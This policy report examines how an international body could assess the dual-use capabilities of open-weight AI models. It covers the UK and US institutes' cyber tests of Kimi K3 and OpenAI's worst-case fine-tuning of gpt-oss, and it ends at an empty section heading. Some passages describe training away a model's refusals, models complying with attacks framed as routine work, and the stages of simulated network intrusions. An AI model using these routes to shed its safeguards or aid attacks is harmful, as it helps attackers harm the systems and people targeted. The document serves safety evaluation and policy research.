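# International Assessment of Dual-Use Capabilities in Open-Weight AI Models

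## Open-weight models and what an international body would have to judge

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained numerical parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Developers in China, the United States, France and several other countries publish such models, and companies, universities and governments build on them. People who want to break into computer networks or make biological or chemical weapons can download the same files. A government that wants to know how much a particular model would help such people has to rely on the developer's tests, the work of a few national institutes and whatever independent researchers publish. No international scientific body is responsible for judging that evidence and reporting on it in a form that could settle what a treaty requires.

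### Weights, and what a developer gives up with them

A language model uses a very long list of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. The model learns these values from numerous examples during training, according to a 2024 study by the US telecommunications agency NTIA. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts. Altering a finished model takes far less money, skill and computing power.

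Users can reach a closed model only through an interface its developer controls, such as a chat application or a paid service that other software connects to. Because the developer keeps the weights on its own computers, it can deal with misuse by screening requests and answers, looking for patterns of abuse, suspending accounts, correcting a fault for every user at once or switching the model off. These measures, and the refusals the model learns in training, are its safeguards. The safeguards often fail. Users share prompts that get around the refusals, and some developers sell fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own examples), which can also weaken the refusals. But the developer can see much of this and respond.

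Publishing a model's weights removes nearly all of the developer's control over its use. The published model includes its trained refusals, but further training can remove them cheaply. Users run the model on their own or rented machines, so the developer sees none of their requests. The only remaining safeguards are whatever the developer did before publication and the licence. *Amazon launches Ergo* (Paul, 2026) describes a typical licence, which lets anyone run, modify and redistribute Amazon's Ergo model, even in commercial products, if they comply with an acceptable-use policy. Such terms may restrain a company with lawyers, but probably not a criminal. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence prohibited it.

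"Open source" is a stricter term than "open-weight", though journalists and developers often use it for any model with public weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition, also asks for code and an account of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none met the data requirement. A Swiss public consortium has met it by publishing the weights, data and training code of a national model. The distinction hardly matters for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run and retrain a model. It matters more to testers, who could use published training data to check what hazardous material a model had learned from.

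### Why a release is final

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot recall them once others have copied them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls release "one-directional". Z.AI published its GLM-5.3 model on 4 September 2026, and within a month Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open models, showed about 410,000 downloads. If Z.AI had then discovered a dangerous ability, Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, could have deterred casual users by removing the files. Anyone who already had a copy could still have posted it elsewhere. The French developer Mistral once distributed a model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that gives no single party the power to stop distribution.

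Altered versions multiply too. Developers have built more than 170,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen series, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news account of Hugging Face's autumn survey. If Alibaba corrects a fault in the original, the correction reaches only those who choose to install it. Very large or heavily used models are the one partial exception. NTIA observed that they tend to run in commercial data centres, where legal demands have more effect than on a private machine.

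Before release, only the developer holds the weights, so a tester who wants to retrain the model has to ask for them. After release, testers can download the model without permission, retrain it as a hostile user would and measure the result. They can then use their findings to warn defenders and inform decisions about later models, but they cannot undo the release. In 2024, NTIA expected that evidence strong enough to justify restricting weights might arrive only after the models concerned had been released.

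The interval between a model's launch and the publication of its weights can be very short. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to paying users on 23 October 2026, and Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) noted its promise to publish the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed that they had appeared on Hugging Face. For about twelve days, outsiders could query the model but could not retrain it. Amazon announced Ergo and published its weights on the same day. Z.AI took longer with GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, Z.AI then widened access through an interface, and it released the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete.

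Some facts are available only to the developer even after a model is released. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of K3.1 Pro before the open release. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from the company's in-house test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, 33.3%. The cuts lowered the score by about a tenth, but the released version still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3. Outsiders can test the released version, but they cannot repeat the comparison because Moonshot did not publish the version trained without the cuts.

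### Abilities with two uses

A dual-use capability is an ability that can serve both legitimate work and serious harm. The standard example from computer security is finding software flaws. A model that finds an error through which an intruder could enter a program helps the program's maintainers, but the same answer shows an attacker where to start. Defenders do use these tools. *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) reported that Hugging Face relied on a Chinese model to investigate a break-in by American models.

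Vaccine researchers routinely need advice on why a laboratory culture of a virus is failing and what to change. A model that can give this advice could also help someone trying to grow a pathogen as a weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

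A test of the ability cannot show how people will use it. Developers also cannot always remove the dangerous use without affecting the legitimate one, because training cuts like Moonshot's may also make a model less useful to a security team.

### Capability, refusal, uplift and harm

When people call a model dangerous they may mean any of four things, and each calls for different evidence.

Capability is what a model can do, and how well, under stated conditions. The conditions matter a great deal because the same model will do more with better tools, more computing time and a more skilled tester. Testers use the term "elicitation" for the effort to draw out a model's best performance.

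A model may be able to write an attack program and still refuse to do it. Assessors can reasonably give a closed model some credit for its refusals and the monitoring around them. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model deserves much less, and that testers should measure what a well-equipped user could extract after retraining it. They say developers should treat an open-weight model as having crossed a danger threshold at a lower level of measured ability than a closed one. They also cite evidence that removing safeguards makes a bigger difference in larger models.

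Uplift is how much better people do a harmful task, or a harmless stand-in for one, with a model than with the tools they already had. A high score on written virology questions does not establish uplift, because the person using the model may lack practical skills that text can't teach, or may already have a good textbook. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of benchmark scores to predict real-world usefulness or risk. Marginal risk, a related idea, is the risk a release adds to what existing tools and models allow.

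The likelihood of harm depends on who attempts it and what obstacles they face. Tse and colleagues distinguish between ordinary users who rely on tricks others have published, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and groups with resources close to those of the model's developer. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, and few people could run it on their own equipment, let alone retrain it. The framework therefore attributes most of the danger from the largest models to well-resourced groups, with the important qualification that one competent team can remove a model's refusals and post the modified version for everyone else.

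Download figures give some support to the first half of that view. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), an account of Hugging Face's summer survey by the Chinese business site 华尔街见闻, reports that models with more than 100 billion parameters make up only 1% of the platform's downloads where model size is known, while models below 1 billion make up 83%. This offers little reassurance, since a single download by the wrong group would be enough. Defences such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and repairing software quickly reduce the risk. They differ between countries, so the same model may pose a tolerable risk in one country and an intolerable risk in another.

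Scientists can measure capability fairly directly. Measuring uplift requires trials with human participants, which are slow and expensive. To estimate the likelihood of harm, scientists would need information about hostile groups, most of which is held by intelligence services. An international body should probably express less confidence in its estimates of likelihood than in its findings on capability and uplift.

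### What openness gives

The case for open weights is strong, and a body that ignored it would lose the confidence of many governments. A hospital or bank can run an open-weight model on its own premises without sending records to a foreign company. Researchers who study how models work internally need the weights themselves, because an interface returns only answers. Independent testers can check a developer's safety claims. Competition from open-weight models also holds down prices. The autumn survey that 凤凰网 summarised lists Z.AI's GLM-5.2 at $4.40 per million output tokens (word fragments), against $50 for Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5. GLM-5.2 beat the Anthropic model in one test of web-page design.

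Open-weight models may give poorer countries and small language communities tools that the market would not otherwise supply. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and receive a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal. It also describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Many of these uses need only small models.

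Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), signed in July by more than 200 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Google, Meta and OpenAI, adds a security argument. The signatories say that if attackers have advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models that they can inspect and adapt, and that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure. Many of the signatories sell services built on open models, so they have an interest in the conclusion. The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace.

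The size of the economic benefits is uncertain. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight AI specifically and had to infer its value from research on open-source software and open science. Mozilla reports that, among the developers it surveyed, open models reach production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The difficulty these developers named most often was the cost of computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that the benefits may outweigh the added risk where a model is not capable enough to be dangerous. On that reasoning, an international body could leave most open models alone and concentrate on the few most capable ones.

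### Who publishes the leading models

In December 2026, those few are mostly Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models, about three months behind the best closed models, and Ergo first among American open-weight models. When Amazon (2026) launched Ergo, it published a comparison with rival models that included scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI agents on coding work.

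| Model | Developer | Country | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | China | 63.3% |
| Ergo | Amazon | United States | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.AI | China | 36.9% |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | France | 30.1% |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines Lab | United States | 12.9% |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | United States | 5.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | United States | 0.0% |
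| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed, for comparison) | Anthropic | United States | 65.2% |

Scores vary widely among open-weight models, so it would be a mistake to treat them as one class of risk. The scores also depend a little on who runs the test; Moonshot reported 65.7% for its own model. Amazon's comparison leaves out DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, two of the most widely used Chinese model families. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test of exploiting software flaws, higher than the released K3.1 Pro.

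Chinese models made up 41% of Hugging Face downloads, according to Stan's report of August 2026. But a model's country of origin can be unclear. 华尔街见闻 reported that most of the American open models above 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese models. A treaty would have to specify whether its duties fall on the original developer, the firm that publishes an altered version, or both.

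A body without Chinese participation could test the strongest open-weight models only after release, when its findings could no longer affect the decision to release them. American participation matters for a different reason. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argued that China would suspect a pretext if the United States proposed joint rules while having no open-weight model capable enough to fall under them. Ergo, released about two months later, makes that suspicion somewhat harder to sustain.

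### Who should assess, by what tests, and with what legal effect

The designers of such a body must decide who should carry out the assessment, which tests would justify a finding, and what legal effect a finding should have. The legal question arises because a binding instrument needs a scope and usually a trigger. A binding instrument is a treaty or protocol that creates duties for the states that join it. Its scope is the set of models, developers or acts it covers, and its trigger is the finding or threshold that brings a duty into force for a given model.

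An assessment body is an international scientific body that tests models, or judges tests done by others, and reports to governments. A regulator decides what developers may do and can penalise those that disobey. An inspectorate checks whether developers or states are keeping their commitments. Özcan and colleagues similarly distinguish evaluators, who assess systems and define thresholds, from the public authorities that turn those thresholds into rules and enforce them.

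Suppose testers find that a model, once retrained, can complete a simulated attack on a company network without human help. The assessment body would report the finding and how confident it was. A regulator would decide whether the developer had to postpone release. Inspectors would visit the developer to confirm that it had run the required tests and was still withholding the weights. They would have to visit before release, because afterwards the weights would already be public.

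Existing international assessments of AI do only the first of these jobs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes itself as not prescriptive, and the United Nations' scientific panel also informs governments without directing them. This restraint makes it easier for rival states to accept the same scientists. It is harder to maintain when a finding automatically triggers a legal duty, because the scientists then exercise part of a regulator's power, and governments will care much more about who appoints them.

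## The joint British and American test of Kimi K3, 2026

Moonshot AI made Kimi K3 available to users on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of Britain's science and technology department, and the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested how well the model could attack computer systems. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. They concluded that K3 performed well below the leading American models but above GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model for such work.

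Scientists from two governments examined a third country's model while its weights were still private, which is much of what an assessment body would have to do routinely. They had no power to delay the release. Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence, according to the trade publication TechInformed.

### Building an exploit from a known flaw

An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to make a program do something its makers did not intend. The institutes measured the model's ability to build exploits with ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. Each task concerns a recent flaw in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model being tested receives a flawed version of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has up to 300 messages to build the most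 powerful exploit it can.

The benchmark awards credit for 16 signs of progress. The easier ones show that the model reached the faulty code or crashed the program. Harder ones show that it could read and write the program's memory at will, or redirect what the program does next. The highest is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. A model's score is the share of these signs it achieved across all tasks.

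Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 24.4%, while the leading American models, which the institutes did not name, averaged 76.2%. K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution, the result an attacker most wants, on any of the 41 tasks. The American models achieved it on 20, on average. K3 often got part of the way through an attack, so its score reflects partial progress rather than success in a third of its attacks.

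K3's score of zero does not rule out a low rate of success. If the tasks were a random sample of similar flaws, a model with a true success rate of 7% would fail all 41 about one time in twenty. The flaws are also all in one program, which Google maintains carefully, so the result is weak evidence of how K3 would do against neglected software.

The institutes tested the American models with the developers' filters and monitoring switched off, to measure the most those models could do. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. CAISI had seen something similar with GLM-5.2, which refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of the ten ExploitBench tasks it received in a separate test of safeguards. Such models may never refuse an attacker who describes the job as ordinary technical work.

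### An attack on a simulated company

The second test used a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which a model attempts a complete attack. The range, called "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, and the institutes estimate that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it.

According to TechInformed, the model surveys the network, breaks in through a web application, steals login details and uses them to move from machine to machine. Later it has to work out how an unfamiliar program operates, exploit a command-and-control system, tamper with the company's software build system, and finally copy data out. The later steps need longer chains of action and more specialist knowledge, so completing half the steps is less than half the work.

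| Model | Average step reached, of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Leading American models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two most reliable |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | not stated |

Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens. K3 completed one full attack, from which UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access to the network.

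The range leaves out much of what makes a real intrusion difficult. It has no human defenders or active defensive software, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. The designers also built in a route from start to finish, which a real network may not have. A bank with a security team would be a much harder target than the range, though a small firm that nobody monitors may be closer to it.

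### How much one success in ten can tell

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If each attempt is independent and the model's chance of success stays the same, the standard exact method gives a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate of about 0.3% to 45% for one success in ten and 26% to 88% for six, so the two intervals overlap.

A direct comparison is more informative than the overlap. If K3 and the model with six successes were equally reliable, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about 6% of the time. For the model with seven successes, the figure is 2%. K3 is therefore very probably less reliable than the best American models, but the test cannot show by how much. The average step reached supports the same conclusion and uses more of the data, because it also reflects how far the failed attempts got.

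This matters for any treaty that uses completion of a range as a trigger. Suppose a duty applied to every model that completed the range at least once in ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 10% would escape the duty 35% of the time by chance, while a model with a rate of only 3% would fall under it 26% of the time. A hundred attempts would give a considerably more precise estimate, since ten successes would put the true rate between about 5% and 18%.

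### The scoring scale

CAISI also combines results from many tests into one score per model. Its method comes from item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who answer questions of differing difficulty. The models take the place of the students. From the whole table of successes and failures, CAISI estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task on the same scale. Written in points, the chance that a model succeeds is:

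chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) / 400))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of success is 50%. A gap of 400 points changes the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) tenfold. If one model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points weaker has odds of 1 to 10 on the same task, which is one success in eleven, or about 9%.

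The same 400-point gap can produce a much smaller difference in success rates on an easy task. If the stronger model succeeds 99% of the time, its odds of success are 99 to 1 and the weaker model's are 9.9 to 1, so the weaker model still succeeds 91% of the time. Two models can therefore have similar scores on an easy benchmark and very different scores on a hard one. CAISI (2026) estimated 800 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, and 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The 460-point gap means that on a task GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time.

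The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. CAISI chose this simple version because it was easy to use and predicted results well, but a model with unusual strengths will fit it badly. The assumption matters more for K3 than for the other models because UK AISI and CAISI estimated K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, while the other models' scores drew on a wider range of cyber tasks. They gave K3 a wider margin of error for this reason, but readers cannot tell from that margin whether K3 would have done better or worse on the skills they left out.

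### Measuring capability lag

Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. To measure it, testers give both kinds of model the same tasks, find the closed model whose results are closest to the open one's, and count the months between their release dates. During this interval, defenders can often use the closed model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have an equivalent without safeguards.

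UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published shortly before K3's weights came out, put the lag at 4 to 7 months. UK AISI tested models on its cyber ranges, including The Last Ones, and on 70 short tasks. The short tasks varied in difficulty from those suited to a technically minded novice to those suited to someone with more than ten years in the field, and each model had five attempts at each one. In 2025 evaluations that it did not publish at the time, the institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

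CAISI estimated a lag of about 8 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It tested the model on nine benchmarks in five fields, only one of which was cybersecurity, and gave each field equal weight. Two months later, it rated GLM-5.2 as level with a closed model from December 2025 in overall ability and with one from February 2026 in cyber ability.

| Open-weight model | Tester | Tasks | Nearest closed model | Lag |
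|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | benchmarks it chose | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | The Last Ones | weaker than Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | five fields | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
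| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | cyber benchmarks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

Estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro range from about two to about eight months, and those for GLM-5.2 range from four to just under seven.

The choice of tasks explains much of the spread. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on one mathematics test, 97% to 92%, but lower on a software test that CAISI had built and kept private, 44% to 60%. Developers report the benchmarks on which they do well, and public questions can end up in training data. Results also differ between long and short tasks. UK AISI could not tell whether models stalled on the range because they lacked a particular hacking skill or because they could not sustain a plan for that long. It treats the range results as weaker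 evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks.

Test scores also depend on elicitation. UK AISI did not specially tune its set-up for the open models and thinks that it slightly underestimated them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. An attacker who concentrated on one model would have time to find such improvements.

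How far K3 appears to trail closed models depends on which ones it is compared with. In CAISI's report of 8 July, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% on ExploitBench and its Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. K3's 32.2% is close to Opus 4.8's score but far from the 76.2% that the institutes used for comparison two weeks later. The two sets of scores are not exactly comparable, as GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in the first and 24.4% in the second. The gap also depends on how success is measured. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). K3 completed it once in July, a lag of about three months by first completion, but it was still much less reliable than the leading models.

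Later estimates are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index from the research group Epoch AI on which GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Epoch's figures therefore put open models further behind in cyber ability than in general ability, whereas CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. The claim that the lag has shrunk since 2025 is plausible, but it is based on a handful of models, and the older and newer British ranges overlap.

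### What an attempt costs

UK AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, about one forty-fifth as much. A full attempt at the range cost roughly $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but the institute ran the open models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed.

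The choice of comparison model matters here too. CAISI compared the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model of similar ability, and found DeepSeek cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. DeepSeek ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

Low prices partly make up for low reliability because users can afford repeated attempts. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and about a 90% chance in 22. Repeated attempts suit an attacker with many poorly defended targets, but against a single well-defended target, the first few failures would probably alert somebody.

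### The follow-up in December

UK AISI said in July that it would test K3 on the same basis as other open models once the weights were public. It published its follow-up, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), on 8 December. The follow-up tested K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on three new ranges with stronger security, where the model performed about as well as a leading closed model from June 2026. UK AISI concluded that the lag had broadly held since July.

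*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the first range in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. The range has 23 steps and imitates a small company network with antivirus software on every machine. In a harder version, where the model starts outside the network with no login details, K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten attempts. A successful run cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, three successes in ten attempts cost about $140 each.

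Neither model completed the hardest range, Zero Energy, in 12 attempts. The range has no planted route, and a security review had found no known way in. UK AISI had reported a week earlier that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. If the lag holds, open-weight models will reach that level during 2027.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training, the training that follows the initial learning from text. The finding that K3 was far behind therefore applied to the model as Moonshot first released it. About three months later, more training had produced a much stronger model from the same base. Few attackers could afford training on Moonshot's scale, but an assessment of an open-weight model still needs some estimate of what further training could add. Worst-case fine-tuning is meant to provide that estimate.

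The December test did not cover exploit development, K3's clearest weakness in July. That weakness may have shrunk since then. Constantin reported that K3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many tasks as K3 on Moonshot's in-house exploit test.

### How limited access narrowed the test

UK AISI and CAISI ran two cyber tests on K3 in a week. They attributed running only a selection of their cyber tests to "the specifics of Kimi K3’s hosting setup" but did not elaborate. By contrast, CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights, ran them on its own servers and, 22 days after release, published 21 pages on cyber ability, mathematics, science, resistance to hijacking and answers to sensitive biological questions.

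*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels for describing the access a developer gives outside testers.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | send requests and read answers | minimal | minor updates, low-risk models |
| AL2, grey-box | also see some internal data, such as the probabilities behind each word | substantial | significant jumps in ability |
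| AL3, white-box | full access, including retraining | comprehensive | very large jumps, or release decisions that depend on the result |

The paper treats time separately. Arrangements range from no access before release to more than 20 working days. The paper also explains how restricted access leads testers to miss dangerous abilities. Safeguards on the public version can hide what the model can do, request limits can leave too few attempts for a reliable result, and answers alone do not reveal everything the model has learned.

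The K3 test seems to fit AL1 at best. By Charnock and colleagues' reasoning, it called for AL3, because the weights were about to become permanently public. But a week of testing is not unusual, even between friendly parties. Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Publishing the weights gives every tester white-box access to the model, but not the training information that AL3 includes. Testers do not always make full use of this access. CAISI did not test any version of GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals removed, and it describes its safeguards results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Faisal reports that UK AISI tested K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's interface. An assessment body would need the staff, computing power and mandate to retrain models, as well as permission to hold them.

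### Can a national institute judge a rival's models?

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, called it a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that "American AI dominates". He also called reliance on foreign AI dangerous and shortsighted. CAISI conducted the evaluation in response to a presidential plan that directs it to study leading Chinese models. It describes itself as a key part of efforts to advance American leadership in AI.

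CAISI's choice of subjects adds to the difficulty. It measured how often DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. Its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, covered censorship and how few people had downloaded the model. A government may have good reasons to study these subjects, but they don't affect whether a model helps attackers. A Chinese official who finds them in the same report as the cyber results has an easy reason to dismiss both.

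The best defence of CAISI is its method and its willingness to publish results unfavourable to American companies. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw DeepSeek V4 Pro's results, published its formula and settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model correctly. It reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than its American counterpart on most benchmarks. It also found that GLM-5.2 was only four months behind in cyber ability, and UK AISI, using different tasks, matched GLM-5.2 to the same American model. Since ExploitBench and K3's weights are both public, a laboratory in Beijing can repeat the ExploitBench test of K3.

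This defence is fairly convincing on the measurements, but weaker where outsiders cannot check, as with private benchmarks and the unnamed American models in the K3 test. British participation helps, but Britain is a close American ally, and China would give more weight to tests that involved more countries.

National pride could also bias a safety assessment toward missing dangers, because an institute under pressure to show that a rival is behind has little reason to work hard at getting the best performance from the rival's model. Shen presented the K3 result as a challenge to Washington's anxiety about Chinese open models. CAISI's use of developers' recommended settings for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 offers some protection against this bias, but those settings are meant for ordinary customers, and an attacker could go further.

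## OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss, 2025

OpenAI published the weights of its two gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025. Before the release, researchers at the company trained the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, further to make it as useful as possible to someone planning a biological attack or a cyberattack. This method, called worst-case fine-tuning, is used to estimate what a hostile user could turn a model into. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compares the fine-tuned model with other models and with human experts. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

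### What a test of the shipped model misses

Developers of earlier open models mostly reported how often the finished model refused unsafe requests, but an attacker can use a modified version. On long written questions about creating biological threats, gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After the researchers trained the refusals away, it scored 62.5%, compared with roughly 20% for human experts. A tester who saw only the first score might have concluded that the model knew nothing useful.

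Removing refusals exposes abilities that a model already has. An attacker can also extend those abilities through specialist training or better tools, and a company that trains a model for legitimate biology or security work may do so by accident. According to Casper and colleagues, people have retrained thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. OpenAI accepted in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that a rigorous test should cover the modifications a malicious party could feasibly make.

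### How OpenAI retrained the model

The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for the better attempts. They first rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals almost to zero and left general ability about the same. They then trained one version for biology, using specialist material and practice with a web browser. They trained another for hacking, using "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI did not release either version.

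Wallace and colleagues considered a technically skilled group of attackers that could collect specialist data and spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training software, which few attackers could match.

OpenAI judged the results against two standards. One was the "High" level in its risk framework, which for biology means that a model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already placed its closed model o3 below that level, so o3 served as a reference point. The other was the performance of models that people could already download, namely DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

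### The biology results

Four in-house tests covered know-how that specialists rarely write down, long questions about creating threats, errors in published laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA), and errors in unpublished procedures that scientists had used (TroubleshootingBench). The scores below appear in the study's charts and in Papernotes' online summary, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

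| Model | Unwritten know-how | Threat questions | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss as released | 68.0% | 0.0% | 26.5% | 23.0% |
| gpt-oss, refusals removed | 67.0% | 62.5% | 22.5% | 23.7% |
| gpt-oss, fully retrained, with browsing | 75.7% | 71.5% | 28.2% | 25.7% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7% | 74.4% | 23.8% | 18.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6% | 66.6% | 15.4% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8% | 76.8% | 22.1% | 16.7% |
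| o3, refusals removed, with browsing | 76.9% | 72.0% | 39.2% | 32.2% |
| Human expert mark | 80% | about 20% | 54% | 36.4% |

Retraining added about two to eight points on the tests other than the threat questions. Most of the gain in unwritten know-how came from the browser. The retrained model stayed well below the expert mark and below o3 on both tests of faulty procedures, which are probably closest to what a struggling novice needs. On unwritten know-how, the gap between the retrained model and o3 is too small to matter much. The study's text puts the retrained model one point above o3, while Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, puts it 1.2 points below, which agrees with the table.

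SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, worked with OpenAI on four further tests covering pathogens, molecular biology, virology troubleshooting and rare expert knowledge. Wallace and colleagues report that the retrained model performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. OpenAI's model card gives a slightly less favorable assessment, placing gpt-oss below o3 in reliability and depth. The outside evaluation did not include two of the three open competitors, Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, because SecureBio finished before they came out.

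### The cyber results and the decision to release

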